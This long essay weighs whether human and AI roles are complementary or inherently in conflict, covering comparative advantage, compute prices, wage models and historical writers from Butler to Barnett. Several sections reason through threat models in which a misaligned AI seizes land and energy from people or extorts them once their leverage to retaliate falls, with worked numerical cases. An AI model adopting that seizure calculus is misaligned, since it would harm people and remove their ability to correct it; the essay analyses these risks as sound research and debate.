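# Whether Human and AI Roles Are Complementary or Inherently in Conflict

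## What the question means: roles, interests and power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs for work that used to require human thought, such as writing software, reading medical scans or drafting contracts. As these systems take on more of that work, some economists, computer scientists and legal scholars expect a lasting division of labour that benefits both people and AI. Others expect a struggle over resources and control that no division of labour can end.

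People who expect human and AI roles to be complementary and people who expect conflict are often answering different questions, even though their views sound opposed. Roles concern who does which task, interests concern who gains or loses from the outcome, and power concerns who can change the terms. People who argue about AI often establish something about roles and then draw a conclusion about interests or power, which does not follow without further argument.

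### A surgeon and a hospital's owner

Suppose a surgeon and a hospital owner together bring in $1,000,000 a year after other costs. Without the owner, the surgeon could earn $200,000 from a consulting practice with no operating theatre. Without the surgeon, the owner could rent the theatre to other doctors for $500,000. Working together therefore adds $300,000, and any salary between $200,000 and $500,000 leaves both of them better off than they would be apart. Their tasks don't determine where in that range the salary falls, because the surgeon operates and the owner runs the building whether the salary is $210,000 or $490,000. Their tasks also don't determine who has the final say when the owner wants more operations in a day than the surgeon thinks safe.

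Their contributions are complements, meaning that each makes the other's more valuable. A better operating theatre makes an hour of the surgeon's time more valuable. A substitute, such as a second surgeon in the same speciality, makes it less valuable because the substitute can take her place. A surgical robot complements her skill if she steers it and can substitute for it if it operates unaided.

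Roles are connected to power through leverage, which is what one party can withhold from the other, or the harm it can do, if cooperation fails. A surgeon has leverage over her employer while the waiting list is full and nobody else can operate. She has much less once her employer can hire three other surgeons, even though her daily work hasn't changed.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, separates two benchmarks. A party's no-interaction baseline is how well off it would be if the other did not exist, which for the surgeon is $200,000. Its disagreement point is how well off it would be if bargaining failed, which can be worse. If the surgeon's contract barred her from practising within fifty miles of the hospital after she left, walking out might leave her with only $120,000. She would then accept a salary of $150,000, even though she would be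 $50,000 a year poorer than if she and the owner had never met. Nobody would have broken a promise or used force. Mohseni fears that people and AI could reach a similar bargain, one that is peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides but leaves people worse off than they were before AI.

Mutualism is a term from biology, used in the debate about AI for a relationship that leaves both parties better off than if they had not interacted. The surgeon's relationship with the owner is a mutualism if she earns $300,000 but not if she earns $150,000, even though she works in both cases.

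Two more terms are specific to AI. Alignment is the degree to which an AI's behaviour serves human interests because its own goals include them. A hospital AI that flags a dangerous dose because the patient's health is among its goals is aligned to that extent. If it flags the dose only because the hospital would otherwise switch it off, it is responding to the hospital's leverage and may stop if the hospital loses that leverage. Independence is the share of its full productivity that AI would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If AI would produce only a tenth as much without them, its independence is 0.1.

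Words such as "goals" and "interests" need care when applied to a machine. Mohseni infers an AI's preferences from what the system reliably does and makes no claim about its inner states. The arguments about conflict require only that an AI behaves as if it has aims, and that these may differ from the aims its developers intended.

### Three ways for economic rivalry to end

Economic rivalry is competition between people and AI systems for jobs, income or the resources used in production. A translator who loses clients to a translation program faces it, and so does a town that shares a power station with a data centre. Predictions that this rivalry will end can mean at least three things, with different consequences.

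On one reading, machines do all the paid work, so people no longer compete with AI for jobs. The two still compete for resources, since machines need electricity and land, and people need food, housing and heat. As Mohseni notes, an AI that could outbid people for land, energy and materials would leave them with less, without any fighting. Full automation also takes away workers' oldest form of leverage, refusing to work.

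On another reading, goods become so abundant that nobody has to compete for them. If the economy grew a hundredfold while people's share of all income fell from 100 percent to 2 percent, people could buy twice as many manufactured goods as before. But the supply of land would not grow a hundredfold. If land went to the highest bidder and everyone spent the same fraction of income on it, people would end up with about 2 percent of it. Mohseni accepts that growth would let an AI satisfy people with a small share of its resources, but replies that this gives an AI that does not care about people no reason to do so. The reply is strongest against an AI whose goal is always better served by more resources. If AI goals stop benefiting from more resources at some point, abundance could leave a good deal for people. Nobody has shown which kind of goal future systems will have.

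The last reading is that ownership and income are no longer in dispute. Everyone has shares, a pension or a guaranteed payment large enough to live on, so nobody has to outcompete machines to make a living. But a right to income from something does not include control over it. A pensioner whose fund holds shares in an electricity company cannot order a power station to shut down. The right also lasts only as long as someone enforces it, so the question of power then concerns whoever does the enforcing.

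One can grant all three at once and still not know who is in charge. In an economy where machines do all the work, goods are plentiful and every person receives a generous income, an elected government might control the data centres and the off switch, or one company might, or the AI systems themselves. These three cases could look identical in every statistic on jobs, prices and incomes until somebody wanted to change something. Wealth cannot settle this kind of dispute, because two parties who disagree about whether to stop a particular system cannot both have the final say. Mohseni makes a related concession. People who care only about consumption would need few resources, and an AI with limited wants would have little reason to harm them. People who also want to be able to correct the AI need one that accepts correction.

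### Butler, Wiener and Licklider

The hope that machines will look after people because machines need them is more than 160 years old. In June 1863, a New Zealand newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which the English writer Samuel Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving faster than animals or plants. He predicted that people would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to people, and would probably be better off for it. He wrote that "our interests are inseparable from theirs", and expected machines to treat people kindly because they would need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors.

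Butler thought the dependence would last until machines could reproduce themselves. He considered that day very remote, but noted that machines already helped make other machines and that people had every reason to encourage this. He ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine. Taken literally, this is an odd conclusion after a forecast of kind treatment, but it makes sense if interests and power are separate. His domesticated humans live comfortably but have lost control of the world, and that loss was enough to make him want to fight. The letter is partly a joke, and its animals are a less comforting precedent than he suggested. Mohseni recalls that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

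*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) takes up Butler's conjecture, quoting him to introduce a mathematical model of human and AI populations. It finds that AI's dependence on people can favour systems that benefit them, but only if people direct their help to those systems, and that this dependence may weaken over time.

In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about the labour market rather than evolution. He argued that automatic machinery has most of the economic properties of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions. A labourer with a pick and shovel could not live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel, and Wiener expected computing machines to do the same to routine mental work. He thought skilled scientists and administrators might survive, but the average person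 would have nothing left to sell that anyone would pay for. He proposed a society based on values other than buying and selling, and expected that achieving it would take a struggle. He took the matter up with American labour unions.

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) considered a proposed "governing machine" that would work out policy from data on markets and opinion. He thought it far too crude to take control of humanity on its own, but he now worried that some people would use it to increase their control over everyone else.

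By the end of the decade he was also considering machines that learn. After 10 to 20 hours of play, a checkers (draughts) program could beat the person who had programmed it, and Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, concluded that such machines had already escaped the complete control of their makers. He compared the situation to slavery. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Speed added to the problem, because a machine that acts faster than people can follow may do damage before anyone knows to turn it off. He wrote that people had therefore better be sure that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. Within twelve years, Wiener had described conflict over jobs, conflict between people, and conflict between people and machines, which are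 separate problems because solving one would not solve the others.

The best-known image of complementary roles comes from J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). A fig tree cannot reproduce without a certain insect, and the insect's larva cannot eat without the tree. Licklider thought people and computers could depend on each other as closely. In 1957 he had logged his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparatory work such as finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He admitted that a sample of one moderately technical person proves little, but he took it to support a division of labour in which computers would do the clerical work and people would choose the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results.

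Licklider thought the partnership between people and computers would probably be temporary, though some readers cite him in support of a permanent one. He called symbiosis "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. Based on an Air Force study group's estimate, he allowed 15 years for the partnership before then, but added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He also said that people would set the goals "at least in the early years". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2023), in *Licklider 1960*, likewise reads him as describing a stage on the way to full automation that would still last long enough to deserve thought.

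### What "inherently" claims

A lot of trouble between people and AI could come from bad design, as when a developer trains a system towards the wrong goal, or from bad policy, as when a government leaves displaced workers without an income. Better engineering or policy could fix these problems. An inherent conflict would remain even after those fixes, because it follows from the relationship itself. The surgeon's dispute with the owner over pay is inherent in this sense. A good contract can make the dispute rare and civil, but no contract can pay the same dollar to both of them. Surgeons and owners mostly keep working together despite this, so an inherent conflict need not be violent or ruinous.

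The claim that human and AI roles are inherently in conflict is false if stated without conditions. Mohseni observes that there would be no conflict if an AI's preferences matched human preferences perfectly. Anyone who defends the word "inherently" therefore has to add that the match will be imperfect, and usually also that AI will keep gaining power relative to people, so that a small mismatch comes to matter more. These are empirical claims that could turn out to be wrong. People also do not all want the same thing. If an AI perfectly served one group, it would be that group's tool, and everyone else's conflict would be with the group using it.

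Most answers to the question come close to one of five positions:

- Trade keeps people useful, because even an AI that is better at everything gains by leaving people the work in which they have a comparative advantage, meaning the work for which they give up least of other goods.
- Conflict fades once people no longer compete with machines for a living, since the struggle for jobs and income was what set the two sides against each other.
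- Law can keep the peace, provided that people and AI systems both have more to gain from shared rules on property and contract than from breaking them.
- A stronger AI outgrows any bargain, so that once it neither depends on people nor stands to lose much by opposing them, only its alignment protects them.
- The real conflict is between people, and AI matters chiefly because it lets those who control it do without everyone else.

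## The case that trade keeps people useful to AI

The argument that trade would keep people useful to AI comes from David Ricardo's work on trade between countries. In 1817, he showed that England and Portugal could both gain by trading cloth for wine, even if Portugal could make both with less labour. Applied to AI, his argument is the strongest economic case for complementary roles because it would hold even if AI were better than people at everything.

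### A cat video for two hamburgers

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online essay, gives an example in which a person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. The AI is 2,000 times more efficient at making hamburgers and 500 times more efficient at making videos, so it has an absolute advantage in both.

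Comparative advantage depends on what the person and the AI each give up to make something. A person who makes a video gives up one hamburger, because the two take the same energy. The AI gives up four, because the 20 joules it uses to make a video would have made four hamburgers. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in making videos.

If the person now trades the AI one video for two hamburgers, the person spends 10,000 joules and gets two hamburgers that would otherwise have taken 20,000. The AI spends 10 joules and gets a video that would otherwise have taken 20. Both would gain at any exchange rate between one and four hamburgers per video. As with the surgeon's salary, the theorem doesn't determine where in that range the rate will fall.

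Even if an AI improved at everything, that alone would not end its trade with people. *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?* (Hendrickson, 2026) gives the example of two growers. Betty can grow 10 carrots or 5 bananas, and Adam can grow 8 carrots or 2 bananas. Betty gives up two carrots for each banana she grows and Adam gives up four, so Adam should grow the carrots. If a new technology makes Adam ten times as productive, he can grow 80 carrots or 20 bananas, more than Betty can of either. But he still gives up four carrots for each banana, so he should still leave the bananas to her. Betty would have nothing to offer him only if she gave up exactly as many carrots per banana as he did.

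### Why scarce computing could protect jobs

The best-known application of this idea to AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), by the economics writer Noah Smith. It describes a venture capitalist called Marc who types faster than his secretary. Marc still employs the secretary because his own time is limited, and he would have to give up time making deals to do the typing himself.

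For AI, Smith thinks the equivalent limit is computing power, or compute. However fast companies build chips, the world has a finite amount of compute at any moment, and human brains and muscles use none of it. Suppose a given amount of compute could earn $1,000 by running an AI doctor for an hour, or $2,000 by running an AI electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 of value in the same hour. The AI is five times as good a doctor, but anyone who used it as one would give up $2,000 to earn $1,000, so it makes more sense to let the human see the patient. Smith adds that a society made rich by AI might pay that doctor very well, since people with enormous incomes would readily pay $2,000 for an appointment.

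Critics usually reply that compute will become so cheap that nobody will need to economise on it. Smith answers that a richer society will want more of whatever AI does best, which raises the value of compute in those uses and makes it more wasteful to use any for medical appointments. The theorem does not guarantee this prediction about demand. If companies built so many chips that a given amount of compute could earn only $100 in its best remaining use, a fifth of it could do $200 worth of doctoring at an opportunity cost of $20, and the human doctor could charge no more than $20 for the same work.

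Evidence on the price of compute is mixed. In a 2026 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel observed that Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had since come out. He attributed this to the growing value of what AI models can do with it. One of his guests, Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch, pointed out that computing has become steadily cheaper for decades, which can be described as its marginal value halving every 18 months. A three-year rise in the rental price of one chip cannot show that this longer trend has ended.

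Hendrickson reduces the choice between a worker and an AI to a single condition. Let *w* be the wage, *c* the price of a unit of compute, and *L(j)* and *A(j)* the amount of task *j* that an hour of labour and a unit of compute get done. An employer will prefer the worker when

*w / L(j) < c / A(j)*,

or, rearranged, when the wage is below *c × L(j) / A(j)*. Take a translator who finishes two pages an hour, and an AI that finishes 200 pages with $1,000 of compute. The AI costs $5 a page, so the translator can find work at any wage below $10 an hour. If the AI becomes ten times as productive and compute costs the same, she can find work only below $1. If the price of compute also rises tenfold, her limit goes back to $10. Her living therefore depends on whether the price of compute keeps pace with what compute can do.

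Hendrickson expects better AI to increase demand for compute and reduce demand for labour, so that wages fall relative to the price of compute until labour is again the cheaper choice for some tasks. Running more copies of an AI would not prevent this, because every copy needs compute and helps bid up the price of compute. He acknowledges that the wage at which labour becomes competitive might be a subsistence wage. Part of his answer is that cheap labour gives people a reason to invent new tasks that use a lot of it. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* makes the objection more sharply, arguing that people could keep a comparative advantage in a handful of leftover tasks, at a fraction of today's pay, without contradicting the theory.

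History gives the optimists some support. Smith notes that the median American earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation, despite half a century of automation. The economist Brian Albrecht explains in *You are not a horse* how automation can raise demand for workers. Cheaper AI lets a firm use fewer workers for each unit of output, but it also lowers the firm's prices, so the firm sells more. If a legal practice needed half as many people per case and took on three times as many cases, it would employ 50 percent more people. If it took on only a quarter more cases, it would lay people off. However, this history is weaker evidence than it seems, because past automation left people with tasks that machines could not do, and the scenario under debate has no such tasks.

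### Work that people want a person to do

Smith's argument works even if buyers do not care who did the work. When they do care, people have extra protection, because a machine cannot provide human involvement. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, bases a forecast on this in *What will be scarce?* (2026). His "relational sector" is work in which human involvement is part of what the customer is buying, including nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare, hospitality and art. He opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making and cut staff, concluded that this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas for each shop.

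Imas uses farming as a precedent. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent their growing incomes on manufactured goods and later on services. According to a 2021 paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that Imas cites, rising incomes account for over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. If AI makes reproducible goods and services cheap, he expects people to shift their spending again, towards things that are valuable because they are not reproducible.

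Imas also has experimental evidence. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, varying what they told bidders about AI's part in making the print and how many copies existed. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-generated print by 21 percent. Imas infers that people regard AI work as endlessly reproducible, even when only one copy exists. The experiment shows that some buyers make this distinction about art, but it does not measure how much more a patient would pay for a human nurse once a machine could do the same job for a tenth of the price. Imas told Patel that economists lack this kind of data and need to collect it, job by job.

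Trammell disputes the forecast with the example of an imaginary economist in Mongolia in 1400, who expected automation to satisfy everyone's desire for horses, yogurt and tents, and concluded that people would end up spending most of their money on singers. People instead invented thousands of other things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing machine-made goods that compete for the same money. Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison. A doctor's day includes insurance forms and calls to drug companies, and AI could take over all of that while patients still paid more to hear a diagnosis from a person. On this view the relational part of the economy is already large, and Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers in such sectors, though many of them spend much of their day on tasks that customers wouldn't mind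 AI taking over.

He accepts that labour's share of total income may shrink, and he thinks the argument works best in rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on making standard goods for export have more reason to worry.

A limitation that matters more for relations between people and AI is that the taste for human company is a human one. As Patel pointed out to his guests, people would spend part of their income on one another and part on machine-made goods, while the machines would buy no coffee from human baristas. The relational sector could give people good reasons to employ each other for as long as they had money, but it would not make them useful to an AI that had no such taste. Smith's case has a similar limit, since he assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, and he lists AI coming to own itself among his worries.

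### What the AI could do instead of trading

In the hamburger example, trade saves the AI 10 joules. Taking the person's 10,000 joules would give it a thousand times as much, enough to make 500 videos, while the person would have made one with the same energy. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* uses the example mainly to make the point that an AI might prefer trade to no trade and still much prefer seizure to both.

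A penalty for failed seizure could deter the AI far more than the prospect of losing the trade. If the AI would lose only the trade by failing, and it cared only about joules, it would attempt the seizure whenever its chance of success was better than 1 in 1,000. If failure also brought a penalty of 10,000 joules, it would need a chance slightly better than even. The same penalty deters less as the stakes grow. Over 100 days of such trades, the AI would stand to gain a million joules by seizure and 1,000 by trade, and the penalty would deter it only if its chance of success was below about 1 percent. Courts that protected the person's property could provide a penalty, provided they could catch the AI and enforce the judgment.

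Ricardo could ignore all this because his theorem compares trade with self-sufficiency. If Portugal refused England's terms, it would still have its own vineyards. A party that can refuse a trade without losing what it has never needs to accept one that makes it worse off. Without that option, the theorem still identifies the most productive division of labour, but it no longer implies that both sides benefit. A slave owner also has reason to assign slaves to the work in which they have a comparative advantage. But a slave who refuses can end up worse off than if the two had never interacted, which in Mohseni's terms means that the disagreement point has fallen below the no-interaction baseline.

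Countries sometimes invade each other, but the essay gives several reasons why they usually trade. One country is rarely better than another at everything, and much of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, so an invader would have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. War also damages the victor, and public opinion may oppose it. These reasons would protect people from an AI that needed their skills and willing cooperation, but they would do much less to protect a power station or a field, which is worth about as much to a new owner as to the old one.

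The theorem also treats the number of traders as fixed. Marc needs a secretary because he cannot make another Marc, but an AI company can run another copy of its software. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman's reply to Smith, argues more generally that the model rests on simplifying assumptions that fail when AI is strong enough. Smith and Hendrickson can answer that copies need hardware, which always costs something, so copying need not eliminate every job. But the cost of hardware also limits wages. If Marc could rent the hardware for a typing copy of himself at $2 an hour, his secretary could not earn more than $2 for the amount of typing the copy does in an hour.

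The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of the objection that AI could seize what people have instead of trading for it in his 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He was answering people who hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, would leave the Earth alone because the rest of the solar system has much more to offer. The Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compared asking a superintelligence to spare that light to asking Bernard Arnault, a businessman then worth about $170 billion, for $77, the same fraction of his fortune. Arnault could easily afford it but would not send the money. Yudkowsky also argued that trade would not help, because comparative advantage does not imply that people can make more out of $77 worth of sunlight than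 a superintelligence could.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, since a person in the hamburger example makes one video from energy the AI could use to make 500, but his comparison with Arnault is weaker. Arnault declines to give strangers his own $77, whereas an AI that took the Earth's sunlight would be taking something people already receive. The comparison therefore also assumes that the AI would lack whatever keeps a billionaire from petty theft, whether conscience, fear of the law or the fact that the money is not worth the trouble. Whether the sunlight would be worth the trouble to an AI depends largely on whether it has an insatiable goal, meaning one that more resources always serve better.

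Katja Grace's essay *We Don't Trade With Ants* answers a comparison often made by people who doubt that an AI would bother trading with humans. Grace argues that ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning places that people cannot reach, and that people would gladly give them food in return. People don't trade with ants because nobody can explain a job to an ant or agree on terms with it. The comparison fails because people and AI systems can already do both in ordinary language.

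Grace's argument about communication removes one obstacle to trade, but others could remain. A very fast AI might lose more by explaining a task to a person, waiting for the result and checking it than it gained from the result, and would then do better to refuse even free help. Being able to communicate also does little to stop one side from taking what the other has. Europeans could talk to the people whose land they took in the Americas, and often signed treaties with them first.

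### Horses and the price of energy

The United States had roughly 20 million horses in the 1910s and about 4.5 million by 1959. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but motor vehicles still replaced them. Smith treats this as the most frightening objection to his argument. He explains that horses took up urban land for stables and a lot of human time, and that their owners found more profitable uses for both. A horse's work still had some value, but less than the cost of keeping the horse.

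Unlike horses, people can agree to the terms of their work, own property, vote for subsidies and trade with one another, and these differences could matter. Imas adds that people cared only about what a horse produced, whereas they sometimes want a service because a person provides it. The American horse population has since recovered to more than 6 million, and riders keep many of those horses for pleasure. This fits Imas's argument but is only modestly encouraging, because most of the earlier loss remains and the recovery depends on what another species happens to enjoy.

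Smith makes an exception for energy, because people need it as well as AI, whereas compute limits only AI. If AI became valuable enough, its owners might bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel, electricity or food. The hamburger example shows how this could happen without theft. A person who owns 10,000 joules gains by using them to make a video and selling it. But someone who has to buy those joules must outbid an AI that could turn them into 2,000 hamburgers, and will get at most four hamburgers for the video. Both people have the same comparative advantage, but only the one who already owns some energy can live on it.

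Smith thinks governments would probably tax AI owners or limit AI's energy use before people starved, but he cites cases in which markets sent a vital resource to distant buyers. Agribusiness uses most of the water in the Colorado River, and historians think that growing export crops worsened a famine in India in the late 1800s. He also doubts that energy will be the main limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that the bottleneck is chipmaking capacity, for which people do not compete with AI. When he reposted the essay in 2026, he stressed its conditions more than he had in 2024. He said that good jobs were possible but not certain, and that he favoured laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need.

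AI and human workers may also draw on the same investment capital. Krugman (2026), in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites an estimate that a typical 200-megawatt data centre for training AI costs $8.2 billion, and reports that such a centre employs only 50 to 150 people once running. American workers have on average about $700,000 of buildings and equipment each, so the same money would equip more than 10,000 workers in other industries. He argues that investment in data centres has so far displaced other investment. His comparison uses averages, and people not hired by other industries may find work elsewhere with less equipment and lower pay. Even so, by drawing away capital that makes workers productive, AI can lower wages before it replaces anyone.

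### What growth models predict for wages

Comparative advantage gives a reason to expect some trade at some price, but economists need a model of the whole economy to estimate that price. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, builds one for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough compute. The paper separates bottleneck work, which is essential to continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In the model, as compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people, because the compute has better uses. Fortune (2026) reports that Restrepo thinks growth may not need much of the work people do today, and that nobody may ever bother to automate it.

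The central assumption is an equation that appears in Restrepo's slides. The amount of any kind of work that gets done is

*X = L + Q/α*,

where *L* is human labour, *Q* is the compute assigned to that work, and *α* is the compute needed to replace one unit of labour. If ten units of compute can replace an hour of someone's work, and a unit of compute can earn $2 elsewhere, an employer can replace that hour for $20. In the long run, Restrepo finds, wages converge to this replacement cost. Smith's doctor keeps her job in such an economy, at a wage that the price of compute determines. Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that one could read the paper as a formal version of the case for trading with ants.

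In the model, labour's share of income also approaches zero as compute grows. Suppose one unit of compute could replace everyone's labour. When the economy has one unit of compute, people contribute half of what it produces. With 99 units they contribute 1 percent, and with 9,999 they contribute a hundredth of 1 percent. Each person's wage need not fall, because the same work still replaces the same amount of compute while the rest of the economy grows. But if all the workers in the 99-unit economy went on strike, output would drop by only 1 percent, so people could keep their jobs and pay while losing most of the leverage that work once gave them.

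Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) finds that the fall in labour's share accounted for 16 percent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. It estimates that the share is still too high to maximise wages in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so further automation should raise pay. These estimates come from decades when machines still needed people for a great deal of work, and they may not apply once that changes.

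Restrepo's result depends on there being some finite amount of compute that can replace any worker. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows what happens if one essential physical task has no such substitute. The title refers to the observation that machines often find it hard to do things that people find easy, such as handling objects. In one standard model, total output is

*Y = A × C^(1−β) × P^β*,

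where *C* is cognitive work, *P* is physical work, and *β* is a number between 0 and 1. If people alone can supply the essential physical work, they receive a fraction *β* of all income however much compute there is. With *β* at 0.3, that would be 30 percent of an economy of any size. The result needs a task that no quantity of compute or robots could ever perform. If the task is merely very expensive to automate, and compute keeps growing, machines eventually take it over and labour loses its guaranteed share.

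Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe a similar pair of outcomes in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They rank tasks by complexity and assume that automation starts with the simplest. If there is no limit to the complexity of the tasks people can do, automation may never reach them all, and wages can keep rising. If there is a limit, machines can reach it, and wages collapse when they do. Smith, who discusses the model at the end of his essay, points out that the change is abrupt. The remaining human work becomes more valuable as machines take over the tasks around it, until they can do the last task too. Labour then changes from a complement to machines into a poor substitute for them. Wages fall a long way but not to zero, because comparative advantage still applies. A worker in this model could not tell from years of rising pay whether the collapse was coming.

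None of these models guarantees a wage that covers food and housing, and all of them rest on the assumption that people keep their property. The remaining case for trade is that, while computing stays scarce and people are free to refuse a bad offer, some work will usually be worth leaving to them, however capable AI becomes. The gain from leaving it to them could be as small as 10 joules. The prices of compute, energy and land would determine whether people could live on their share of that gain. People might also lose the property they already had, depending on what an AI or its owners stood to lose by taking it.

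## The case that conflict fades once people no longer compete with AI for a living

The case for trade depends on people having something to sell, but other optimists expect peace even without that, because they attribute conflict between people and machines to the struggle for jobs and income. The English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s were defending their wages, and anyone with a secure income from elsewhere had little reason to join them. If AI did all the paid work and everyone received a share of the proceeds, nobody would have a wage to defend.

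If people no longer competed with AI for a living, they would have one less motive for conflict. But that would not give a powerful AI with no use for people a reason to support them, or even to leave them alone. Optimists offer three reasons to think it would: supporting people would take only a small share of abundant resources, an AI that doesn't need people has little reason to harm them, and people would still choose the goals that machines work toward.

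### What it would cost to support everyone

World output is now roughly $14,000 per person per year. If it grew a thousandfold while the population stayed the same, 0.1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone $14,000 a year. One percent would give everyone $140,000, well above today's average even in the United States. Output would take about 234 years to grow that much at 3 percent a year, or about 26 years at 30 percent, a rate the world economy has never come near.

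Governments in rich countries already spend about a fifth of national output on pensions, health care and other social programmes, so they could easily afford 0.1 percent. This is a good reason to expect less conflict over income if people control the proceeds of automation, but a weaker one if an AI controls them. A tenth of a percent of that future economy is as large as the whole world economy today, and an AI that did not care about people would give up whatever else it could do with those resources. Growth reduces the share of output needed to support people, but they still need as many fields and power stations as before.

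The figure of 0.1 percent also assumes that the things people buy don't become more expensive. Suppose people spend a fraction *θ* of their income on land and other things in fixed supply, and the price of these rises as fast as total output while other prices stay the same. If output grows by a factor of *g*, the share of it needed to buy everyone what they buy today is

*θ + (1 − θ) / g*.

With *θ* at 5 percent and *g* at 1,000, the share is about 5.1 percent, roughly 50 times the original estimate. The share would never fall below 5 percent, however large the economy became. Prices might rise more slowly than this, since builders can add floors and people can live on smaller plots.

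The supply of energy and computing can grow, though perhaps not as fast as demand. In his newsletter, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes Dwarkesh Patel's argument that demand from AI systems could make computing at least ten times as expensive in the coming years. If a household spent a tenth of its income on things that run on computing, and their price rose tenfold, its usual purchases would cost 1.9 times as much. Richer bidders could price out people who live on a fixed payment. Governments could prevent this by tying the payment to total output, or by giving people land and energy instead of money, but they would need the power to keep doing so.

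Some human wants depend on having more than other people. In 1930, the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that his generation's grandchildren would work 15 hours a week, but he noted that while people's absolute needs can be met, their desire to feel superior to others may be insatiable. Economic growth cannot satisfy that desire for everyone, because only a tenth of the population can be in the top tenth. This need not cause conflict with AI, since people can compete for rank among themselves. Chess players still care who the human champion is, decades after computers became better than all of them. But this kind of separation does not work for final authority over a decision, which people and AI systems cannot both hold.

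### Why an AI might leave people alone

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett (2024) mainly proposes giving AI systems legal rights. In a reply to a critic beneath the essay, he separately considers what happens once AI no longer needs human labour. He thinks that in the short run people will control enough of the physical world to make attacking them a bad idea. In the long run, he expects AI to be able to harm people more easily but to gain less by getting rid of them, because they will have less influence.

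His example is hunter-gatherers, who almost never interfere with anyone else's plans. Nobody needs to oppose them, because they don't control the world's major governments. If they did, someone who strongly disagreed with their policies might have reason to oppose them.

The example works only because hunter-gatherers do not run governments. On this argument, people would be safe because they could no longer get in an AI's way. People who could still shut down AI systems or veto their projects would not have that protection. Barnett's argument is therefore about how people might live safely after losing control, and it offers no way to keep it.

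Whether conflict fades also depends on how quickly people lose the power to interfere with an AI and the power to retaliate against it. Suppose that human interference costs an AI $100 billion, and that attacking people would end the interference but provoke retaliation costing $300 billion. The AI would be better off leaving people alone. If people then lose 90 percent of both powers, interference costs $10 billion and retaliation would cost $30 billion, so peace is still the better choice. Now suppose that an attack would also gain the AI $25 billion worth of land and energy that people use. Before the decline, an attack would gain the AI $125 billion at a cost of $300 billion. Afterward, it would gain $35 billion at a cost of $30 billion. Attacking becomes worthwhile because the costs of interference and retaliation have fallen while the land and energy have kept their value.

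Hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to farmers and states that had nothing to fear from them. Botswana's government moved San people out of the Central Kalahari Game Reserve in 1997 and 2002, and they regained the right to live there only because a court ruled in their favour in 2006.

Barnett recognises this problem and compares it to the way people kill wild animals by clearing forests, even when the animals threaten nobody. He gives three reasons to expect better treatment for humans. People can negotiate, plan and organise, so they would be easier than animals to include in a society run by AI. AI systems might also adopt a norm against harming weaker agents, because each could one day be weaker than its successors, much as people protect the elderly partly because they expect to grow old. And people might keep up by enhancing themselves or transferring their minds to computers.

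The comparison with old age is the most interesting of these because it would give even a selfish AI a reason for restraint. But no AI will become human, whereas people who protect the elderly expect to become old themselves. A norm that covered outdated AI systems but not people would protect a selfish AI's future just as well and require it to give up less. People who enhanced themselves by moving into computers would need computing power, which AI systems would also be competing for, and people who kept their bodies would be no safer than before.

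The critic's sharpest objection was that two sides can usually find a settlement they both prefer to war, but the settlement may amount to extortion. Suppose people own 100 units of wealth before AI arrives, and AI raises the total to 100,000. If an AI could take everything by force at a cost to itself of 50 units, people could get at most 50 for giving way peacefully. They would have half as much as before AI, even though total wealth had grown a thousandfold. As the AI grew stronger and the cost of a war fell to 5 units, the most people could get would also fall to 5.

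Barnett replied that even such an outcome would leave people no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much additional value. He thought people could still secure a "comfortable retirement", but acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. In Mohseni's terms, he was predicting that people would stay above their no-interaction baseline. A larger total makes that possible, but in this example people's share depends entirely on the cost of a war.

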